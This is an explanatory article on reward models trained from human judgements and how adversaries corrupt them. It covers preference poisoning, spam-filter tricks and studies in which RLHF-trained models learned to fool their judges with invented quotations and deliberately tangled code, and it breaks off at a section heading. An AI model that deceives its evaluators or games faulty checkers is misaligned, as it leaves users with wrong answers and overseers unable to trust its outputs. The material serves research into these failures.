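# Reward models trained on human judges whom adversaries are trying to fool

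## How human judgements train a system, and what it means to attack the judge

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs people would approve of. Developers train one because asking people is slow and expensive. A chatbot in training produces far more answers than anyone could read, so a small group of people rate a sample, the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then use its predictions in place of human ratings. Much of the way chatbots write comes from this process. Spam filters that learn from a "report spam" button and moderation systems that learn from reviewers' decisions work in a similar way.

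A person who rates items is a judge, or labeler, and each recorded judgement ("A is better than B", "this is spam") is a label. An adversary is anyone who benefits from a wrong or misleading label and acts to get it. Spammers and fraudsters are obvious examples, but a chatbot in training can play the same role without intending to. If its wrong answers get better ratings when they look right, training will make it produce more wrong answers that look right. An adversary can attack the trained model, which may misjudge some inputs, or the judges whose labels trained it.

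### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and leading developers have since used the method extensively. Judges compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a learning algorithm then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this loop to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, yet about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the loop to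 train a model to summarize Reddit posts, and came with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 40 contractors to write example answers and rank a model's outputs. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

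The reward model in these language projects is itself a language model, altered at the last layer so that it puts out a single number, r, for any answer it reads. Fitting it requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices as likely as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the comparisons.

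The formula can also be used to infer the gap between two answers' scores from the judges' votes. If judges pick answer A over answer B three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 points in A's favour. The gap is the same whether A is better or merely looks better, because it is calculated only from the votes.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for bad votes by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption suits a tired or careless judge, but not one who errs on exactly the items where somebody benefits from the error. Training magnifies such errors far more than random ones.

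With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the model that produces the outputs. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's answer to it, and π_ref is the policy before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The larger it is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freedom it has to seek a higher score. Stiennon and colleagues apply the penalty to each answer, as β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before loses about 2.3β points of reward.

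The penalty has two stated purposes. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Neither purpose concerns whether the judges were right. If judges reliably approved a certain kind of wrong answer in the training data, the penalty gives little protection against it, because the reward model was trained on such answers.

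A simpler method, best-of-n, applies the same pressure without training the policy at all. The policy writes n answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score:

output = the y_i with the largest r(x, y_i), for i = 1, …, n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance between the original policy and the outputs chosen by selecting the best of n as KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. This distance is 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Experimenters find the method handy because they can adjust the optimization pressure by changing n.

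Developers can then show judges the new policy's answers, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. The policy therefore influences its own training data, because the judges mostly see answers that some version of it wrote.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. When a program checks the answers, there is no human judge to fool, although a policy may still exploit flaws in the program. Lambert describes human preference as mainly shaping the style of answers and capturing tastes that are hard to quantify. Judgements on these matters are also hard to check.

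### The same loop in spam filters and moderation

A mail provider puts a "report spam" button beside each message and records every press as a label. It fits a classifier to these labels and uses it to decide which later messages reach the inbox. Similarly, a social platform fits a classifier to its reviewers' decisions about whether posts break the rules, then uses it to hide or remove later posts. People usually label these items one at a time instead of comparing pairs, so the Bradley–Terry formula isn't needed. As with other reward models, people judge a sample, and a model that predicts their judgements handles everything else.

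Something also has to optimise against the model, as the training algorithm does in RLHF. In spam and moderation, people do this by trying variations and keeping whatever gets through, which is best-of-n by hand. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on the defence of Gmail, describes underground services that let customers test a malicious file against all the anti-virus software before sending it. A customer who does this selects the output that the classifiers rate most harmless.

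These systems differ greatly in who their judges are. Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 contractors with a screening test, whereas anybody with an email account can press a report button, including the spammer. Moderation falls in between, because the platform employs or contracts the judges but they see material that outsiders chose to post. These differences determine which attacks are easy, so results from one system may not hold for another. Evidence that a false report shifts a spam filter does not show that a chatbot's reward model would shift in the same way, even though both systems have the same kind of feedback loop.

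### What is right, what judges say, and what the model predicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people usually lump together as "human feedback".

The oracle judgement is the verdict that well-informed experts would reach with enough time. It is the standard of correctness, but it costs too much to collect at scale. For questions about a long passage, Wen and colleagues used answers that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. For programming problems, they used an average of 34 tests per problem.

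The human judgement is the verdict an actual judge gives in the time available. In the same study, judges had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and ten minutes for a program.

The reward model's score predicts the human judgement. Training uses this score because it is the only one of the three quantities that a computer can produce millions of times.

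In the programming half of the study, Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they built a substitute based on how people check code, which rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. The substitute's verdicts correlated with those of human judges at 0.59, nearly as closely as one judge's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.49. One should expect a good reward model to track the judges' verdicts more closely than correctness does, since its purpose is to match them.

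Stiennon and colleagues encountered both gaps in the summarization work. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor, a gap between the judges and the people who had hired them. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, after which labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the oracle judgement for summaries is itself somewhat ill-defined. The other gap, between judges and reward model, concerned length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models preferred it only 62.6% of the time. That model was more biased toward long summaries than its human judges were.

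Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

### A test for an attack on the judge

When a system of this kind goes wrong, we can locate the fault by asking whether it would remain if the reward model returned, for any output, the verdict that the judges would give.

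If a fault would disappear were the reward model a perfect copy of its judges, the model copied them badly. If the fault would remain, the problem is in the judgements or in what honest judgements reward. Ordinary human error can also cause faults that remain, so a fault is the result of an attack only if an adversary gains from it and works to cause it.

Gao and colleagues show that optimizing against a reward model can go wrong even when no one has fooled the judge. Human judges were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model as the judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher, so every label was correct by construction. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimized against the smaller models. The policy's score from the small model kept rising, while its true score rose at first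 and later fell. For best-of-n, the true gain followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Optimizing against the judge directly would remove this fault, because the judge's score is the true score in this setup.

More labels help with faults like this, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, some of them with noise added to the preferences. The largest true gain from optimization rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the growing term by about 40%. More labels don't help when the judges are being fooled, because they only bring the reward model closer to the wrong target.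 The model will still do well on held-out labels, since those come from the same judges.

A spammer once fooled Gmail's filter without fooling its human judges, the email recipients. According to Bursztein, the spammer noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put an extra part first, where recipients would not see it, and filled it with the names of reputable domains. The filter processed this text along with the spam, but recipients saw only the spam. Anyone who opened the message could still recognize it as spam and report it, which gave the filter a correct label to learn from. A filter that matched recipients' verdicts perfectly would therefore have blocked the message.

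Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting only the reward model does less harm than also fooling the human judges, because people who recognize a bad output can reject it. They also argue that it is easier. A policy in training receives the reward model's score but has no direct contact with the judges, so it can fool them only with a trick that works on both the reward model and people. When they trained a policy on the oracle judgement instead of the imitation of human judgement, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which shows that flaws in the training signal matter and that the training algorithm alone does not produce misleading answers.

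### Four routes to a bad lesson

An adversary can make wrong outputs look right. The judge sees the real item and assesses it honestly but gets it wrong, because the item is built to pass the checks a person will make in three or ten minutes. The adversary may be a fraudster or a policy that training has pushed toward outputs that pass those checks.

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that a comparison records which answer is better but not why. Suppose a model's better answers also happen to promote a brand. Judges who honestly choose the better answers will then also be choosing the ones that promote the brand. The test for an attack on the judge needs some care here, because only part of the damage is in the reward model. The reward model comes to favour the brand for its own sake, which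 a perfect copy of the judges would not do. But Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-n with outside reward models that had no bias of their own, and the share of biased answers still grew with n, because the better answers were the biased ones. Some of the fault therefore remains even when the scoring is fair. Calling this an attack on the judge is slightly loose, since the judge has made no mistake, but it belongs with the others because the adversary gets the result through the judge's honest choices.

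A third possibility is to leave the judge's reasoning alone and control what the judge sees. Cloaking, for instance, means showing reviewers a harmless version of a page or advertisement and everyone else the real one. This is nearly the reverse of the hidden attachment in Gmail's case, where the camouflage was meant for the filter rather than the person. An adversary can also add to reviewers' workload, since reviewers with too many items to handle give each one less attention.

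The most direct attack is for the adversary to supply the judgements. Spammers have reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" in bulk, and someone who got into a pool of paid labelers could similarly submit comparisons that favor the outputs they want. This deceives no honest person, because the adversary's own labels become the training data. A reward model that reproduced those labels perfectly would reward whatever the adversary wanted.

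### An older map, and the assumption underneath it

Computer-security researchers had classified attacks on learning systems well before anyone trained a chatbot on human judgements. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses three axes. The first, influence, distinguishes Causative attacks, which affect what the system learns through its training data, from Exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes the finished classifier already makes. The second separates attacks that let harmful items in from attacks that get harmless items blocked. The third ranges from attacks on a particular item to attacks on a broad class of items.

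The hidden attachment is an Exploratory attack in this classification, and its purpose was to let harmful mail in. Attacks on the judge are Causative, because they change what the system learns from its data. But not every Causative attack is an attack on the judge, as an example from Barreno and colleagues shows. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The recipient correctly treats the first message as harmless. A filter that counts words and ignores their order cannot tell the two apart, so by learning to pass the first message, it also learns to pass the pitch. This is an attack on training data, but it fails the test for an attack on the judge, because recipients can read word order and a filter that matched their verdicts perfectly would block the pitch.

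The taxonomy can easily accommodate attacks on the judge, but the formal analysis does not cover them. Barreno and colleagues assume that whoever trains the system can find out the correct label of each training item, for example by classifying it manually. They add that when people have carefully labelled the data by hand, it is sometimes safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose the labels. That is a reasonable simplification for a filter under attack from obfuscated spam, but in all four routes the adversary targets the hand-labelling itself.

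## Why targeted labelling errors do more harm than random ones

Random labelling mistakes harm a reward model far less than mistakes on the outputs an adversary wants approved. A worked example shows why, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the training objective from the previous section.

### Random flips weaken a preference but do not reverse it

Suppose judges prefer the better of two outputs 80% of the time, and then something unrelated to the outputs, such as a slip of the mouse, flips 10% of the labels. The better output keeps nine tenths of its 80% and picks up one tenth of the other 20%:

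0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the preference after random flips as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the original preference and ε is the chance of a flip. Flips therefore multiply the distance between the preference and an even split by 1 − 2ε, so the better output stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8 and the preference falls to 0.74. The reward gap that best fits the votes shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but the reward model still ranks the two outputs correctly.

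Now suppose the worse output is deceptive, such as a program that passes every test a judge is likely to try, and judges prefer it 60% of the time. Nobody has flipped a label, but the best-fitting reward gap is now ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of the deceptive output. Starting from an 80% preference for the better output, random errors would have to flip two of every three labels to produce the same result.

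### How training turns a small gap into a common output

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution if the policy is free to take any form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we take the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of the deceptive output against the honest one by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). That is about 58 at β = 0.1 and 3,325 at β = 0.05. If 1% of the original policy's outputs were deceptive, the share rises to about 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05.

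With no deception but 10% of labels still flipped at random, the worse output's share would fall from 1% to about one in 3.5 million at β = 0.1. With the deception, its share rises to 37%. The KL penalty does little to prevent this rise, because the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 1.0, less than the 1.8 for best-of-16 sampling.

Best-of-n depends only on which output scores highest, not on the margin, so a gap of 0.405 between deceptive and honest outputs does as much damage as a gap of 4. If 1% of outputs are deceptive and these always outscore honest ones, the system picks a deceptive output whenever the n candidates include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

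These figures rest on strong assumptions: the reward model matches the judges' preferences exactly, every output belongs to one of two types, all outputs of a type get the same score, training reaches the optimum, and the judges don't get any better at spotting the trick. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what any particular system will do.

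In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop the assumption that all outputs of a type score alike. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their mathematics applies to any unwanted trait. They prove that KL-regularized training makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among outputs with the trait than among those without it. When optimization is strong (small β), a few very high-scoring outputs can dominate this average, so a trait can spread even if outputs with it score badly on average.

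In their analysis, judges who are mildly fooled most of the time can still steer a model away from deception if they sometimes catch it with near certainty. Under weak optimization, and if the judges' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, whether a trait becomes more or less common depends on the average log-odds that judges prefer an output with the trait to one without it. Decisive rejections weigh heavily in that average. Nine comparisons in which judges prefer the deceptive output 60% of the time add 3.6 to the total log-odds, but a tenth in which they reject it 99% of the time subtracts 4.6.

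Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions as n grew, and less common on the others.

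Biases much smaller than 60% could matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if stressful working conditions shifted a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points. An even preference would become 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 and would multiply the odds by 3.3 at β = 0.1. They present this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured such a shift in real preference data.

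### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose judges err on 10% of ordinary comparisons, which make up 95% of the data, and on 60% of the comparisons that involve a deceptive output, which make up the other 5%. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.125

A developer who checks a random sample of labels will find the judges right 87.5% of the time. A 12.5% error rate would do little harm if the errors were purely random, but the developer can't tell from the overall figure that the judges are wrong more often than right on one comparison in twenty.

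Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a way to see what this does to training. They study reinforcement learning in which a checker accepts or rejects each answer, and define J as the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For a given prompt, the share p of wrong answers changes over training as

dp/dt = −c · J · p²(1 − p)²

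where c is a positive quantity that depends on the learning rate and the spread of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows this down. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the checker while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and accuracy did switch from rising to falling as J crossed zero.

If the error rates above belonged to a checker that was wrong equally often in both directions, J would be 0.75 overall, which predicts steady learning, but −0.2 on the deceptive 5%. The equation applies to each prompt separately, so a high average J doesn't stop training from going wrong on the prompts where J is negative.

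### What learning theory proves about bad labels

Theorists were studying noisy labels long before reward models existed, mostly for classifiers that sort items into two groups. Under random noise, each label flips independently with the same probability. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the classic result that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate safely below one half.

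Malicious noise is far harder to handle than random noise. An adversary who knows everything about the learner replaces a share η of the examples with items and labels it chooses. Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* emphasizes that this limit holds for any sample size.

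Suppose two candidate rules agree on everything except one kind of item, which makes up a share ε of the honest data. Honest labels for that item then make up a share (1 − η)ε of the whole dataset. If the adversary can add equally many opposite labels, the learner sees both labels equally often, whichever rule is true, and can only guess. This requires η to be at least (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to the limit above. At η = 5%, the lowest error anyone can guarantee is about 5.3%.

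An error floor of 5.3% may be tolerable for a classifier facing ordinary inputs, but a policy in training doesn't produce ordinary inputs. It moves toward whatever the reward model overrates, so most of its outputs can end up coming from a small region where the reward model is wrong.

Item-dependent noise falls between these two models. The flip rate varies with the item, with or without an adversary. If the rate is below one half for every item, the most common label for each item is correct, and in principle enough data will reveal it. If the rate for an item exceeds one half, its most common label is wrong, and no one can tell from the labels alone. This is the case for the deceptive output in the example, which has a 60% error rate.

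Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse an adversary who chooses which preference labels to flip. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the simple policies they study, flipping a label adds a vector to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. This vector depends on the two answers being compared but not on the current policy. Random flips therefore mostly cancel part of the signal. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the signal at the start of training is multiplied by 1 − 2ε on average. An adversary can instead select flips whose vectors add up to move training toward a policy of its choice.

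Such an adversary still faces limits. Yang and colleagues show that the number of flips needed grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data pull away from the adversary's target. Some targets cannot be reached with a given number of flips, and finding the smallest set that works is computationally hard in general. The section on poisoned preferences covers how many labels adversaries have needed in practice.

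### What happens when researchers plant the errors

The cleanest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from training with a program as the judge. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker whose errors they could control precisely. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected every answer written in English also mostly delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and kept learning.

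Wrongly accepting answers did lasting damage when the models could learn what triggered the error. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", they wrote something that looked like code and put an arbitrary number where the output should be. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

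The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes well. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse because all the remaining mistakes pushed the model in the same direction.

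Random noise can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards, but another collapsed when 30% were flipped. With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can cut a trained model's win rate by 30%. Random errors only slow learning in the idealized theory, and this is roughly true in many experiments, but a developer with a limited budget may never recover the lost performance.

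Systematic errors aren't always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that let some wrong programs pass without a planted trigger. Training did not amplify those programs in any of the three families tested, which fits Rad and colleagues' prediction for a checker that is too lenient but still right on average. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, clustered on tasks that one could have identified in advance. The paper concludes that "averages are the wrong resolution" for checking rewards.

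Gupta and Joshi explain the mixed record by arguing that an error's harm depends on whether the policy can find and reproduce it, so a systematic mistake does little harm if nothing the policy can easily vary will trigger it. They also point out that there is no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random noise.

All of these judges were programs, but there is similar evidence from simulated people. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to combine several judges' scores, and the model's fit to preferences (R²) dropped below 0.40 when half the simulated annotators were systematically biased. Extending these results to human judges is still an inference. It is reasonable because the policy is trained on the score in the same way whatever its source, but people may notice a repeated trick, which a fixed checker cannot do.

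### When more data or a robust loss helps

Collecting more data and using loss functions designed to tolerate noise both work well against random labelling errors.

Collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes, but more slowly when judges share the same working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. No number of labels removes a bias that the judges share. If they prefer the deceptive output 60% of the time, even a million comparisons will still produce a reward gap of 0.405 in favour of that output.

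If an outsider can submit only a fixed number of labels, collecting more honest data dilutes them. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the original dataset. More data doesn't dilute the bad labels that honest judges give to deceptive outputs, because each new batch contains a similar share of them.

More data also help with reward over-optimization, the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Judges can see that decline, so a developer who shows them the new outputs will find their ratings falling and can stop training earlier or collect fresh labels. When the outputs fool the judges, the ratings keep rising, so the developer can't tell from them when to stop.

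A robust loss uses an estimate of the flip rate to undo the flips. If 10% of labels flip at random, it correctly recovers the original 80% preference from the observed 74%, since (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8. The same correction raises the preference for the deceptive output from 60% to (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 62.5%, and at β = 0.1 the deceptive share after training is then 63% instead of 37%. The correction assumes that noise has weakened a true preference, so it strengthens any preference in the labels. Two established robust versions of DPO, cDPO and rDPO, also assume a single flip rate for all comparisons.

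Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison, using the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. When the estimate exceeds one half, their method can reverse the direction of training on that comparison, which improves on a uniform correction that can't do this. However, they assume that the judge's opinion is correct and that flips have an external cause, such as distraction or tampering. A judge fooled by a deceptive answer records a sincere but mistaken opinion. The method would help only if length, wording or score revealed the deception, and an adversary has a strong incentive to prevent that.

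Reward learning usually assumes one fixed "rationality" parameter, which sets how consistently people choose the output with the higher reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that adjusting this parameter in response to detected bias produces better reward models, even when the detection is imperfect. So a rough idea of where judges go wrong is already useful. But a positive rationality parameter only changes how strongly a preference counts, so reversing a wrong preference requires other information.

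If developers can detect the unwanted trait directly, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of any output that shows it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the trait more common. In the two-type example, it equals the gap, 0.405. They warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that the policy may learn to exploit its errors. Deception is even harder to penalize this way, because a reliable detector would amount to a better judge, which developers could have used to label the data in the first place.

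*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* proves, for linear classifiers, a limit on how much malicious noise any method that minimizes a convex loss can tolerate. The standard loss for reward models, Bradley–Terry, is convex in the scores. Some other algorithms can tolerate somewhat more noise, but Kearns and Li's limit applies to every algorithm. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, only rechecking the labels worked when the wrong ones were drawn from the model's own typical mistakes. A noise correction failed even when researchers gave it the true error rates.

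### What changes over repeated rounds

The damage can compound when developers repeat the cycle of labelling and training. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, one round raises the deceptive share from 1% to 37%. If the developer starts the next round from the new policy and measures the KL penalty from there, and judges are still fooled at the same rate, the odds grow by another factor of 58 and the share reaches 97%. Two such rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05, because the second round's penalty doesn't include how far the first round moved the policy.

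The rate of labelling errors also changes between rounds. When judges compare two randomly drawn outputs, 2% of comparisons pair a deceptive output with an honest one at first, and 47% do after the first round. If judges mislabel 60% of those pairs and 10% of the rest, the overall error rate triples from 11% to 33%. After the second round, such pairs make up only about 6% of comparisons, because few honest outputs are left. Judges then have little chance to favor honesty, even if they have learned to recognize it.

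Fresh labels would correct this cycle if the only fault were that the reward model imitated the judges imperfectly. Hahm and colleagues tried repeated rounds of RLHF to remove biases that the policy had introduced into its own preference data, but could not fully remove them without losing quality.

Automated judges provide some evidence that error rates drift this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, though this was measured outside training. They also describe a training run in which a weak judge of medical answers got a growing share of the criteria it newly marked as met wrong, rising from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

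A human adversary can adapt deliberately. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who watches every update before choosing the next false data point. It cites earlier work showing that such attackers can do significantly more damage than those who must corrupt a dataset all at once. More training doesn't remove the attacker's influence. For example, if a learner estimates an average by moving its estimate slightly toward each new data point, and 5% of the points come from an attacker who always submits the value z, the estimate settles around 0.95 times the true average plus 0.05z. The paper can bound the worst case for problems of this kind and for linear classifiers, but these are much simpler than language models.

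Occasional correct judgements can interrupt the cycle, but how often they are needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued early was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger but learned to give the right answer alongside it.

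## Wrong answers made to look right: models that learn to mislead their judges

The worked example in the last section assumed that judges prefer a deceptive output to an honest one 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues studied whether training on human approval really produces deceptive outputs, using about 150 hours of work by human judges. They describe their study as the first systematic one on this question.

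### The experiment on reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model must read a long passage, pick one of two possible answers to a question and argue for it. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it must write a working Python program. They used Llama-2-7B for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for APPS. They first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it to maximize a reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF.

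The researchers tried two reward models on the reading questions. One was specific to the task and learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about such questions. The other was general and learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give two chatbots the same prompt and pick the better reply. For programs, the researchers used the substitute based on the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

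The judges were more careful than casual raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial round that removed those who simply agreed with the model. They kept 10 of 20 students to judge the programs, dropping careless ones and some who appeared to be pasting in ChatGPT's verdicts. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, while verdicts on programs earned between $1 for a confident mistake and $9 for a confident correct answer. Judges worked within the three- and ten-minute limits and could run the programs on their own tests. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

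Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, rose much more. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
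|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than guessing. If about half of the answers were right, J in Rad and colleagues' equation fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, so wrong answers would be expected to take over if these judges supplied the reward from then on.

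The judges kept up their effort after the model was trained, using the full three minutes on reading questions as before. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Most judges still got worse individually. On the reading questions, they also became fully confident in more wrong answers, but the pay scheme discouraged "unsure" verdicts, so their stated confidence isn't a true probability.

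In the comparison run, which trained the model on the oracle judgement, wrong answers misled people far less often. Judges assessed 160 of the 250 questions for this run. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model was not trained to argue well, and judges were often unsure. On the programs, judges became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

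### What the misleading answers looked like

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the original model argued vaguely for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, which named economists and gave figures in the billions. A judge agreed because of the "statement and statistics". On other questions, the trained model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which can fool even a judge who looks them up.

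The trained model also argued more consistently. The original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, the faults were subtler, such as a mistaken claim about cause and effect.

The clearest example among programs is a pair of wrong solutions to the same problem. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its logic was in a clearly named function where a judge could find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%. It was a tangle of nested loops and conditions, so the judge gave up on reading it and wrote tests instead. The program passed all of the judge's tests, and the judge approved it. Across the sample, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the mistakes that judges look for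 first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human judges too, so a developer who spot-checks a few outputs may also conclude that the model has improved.

### A dispute over the reading questions

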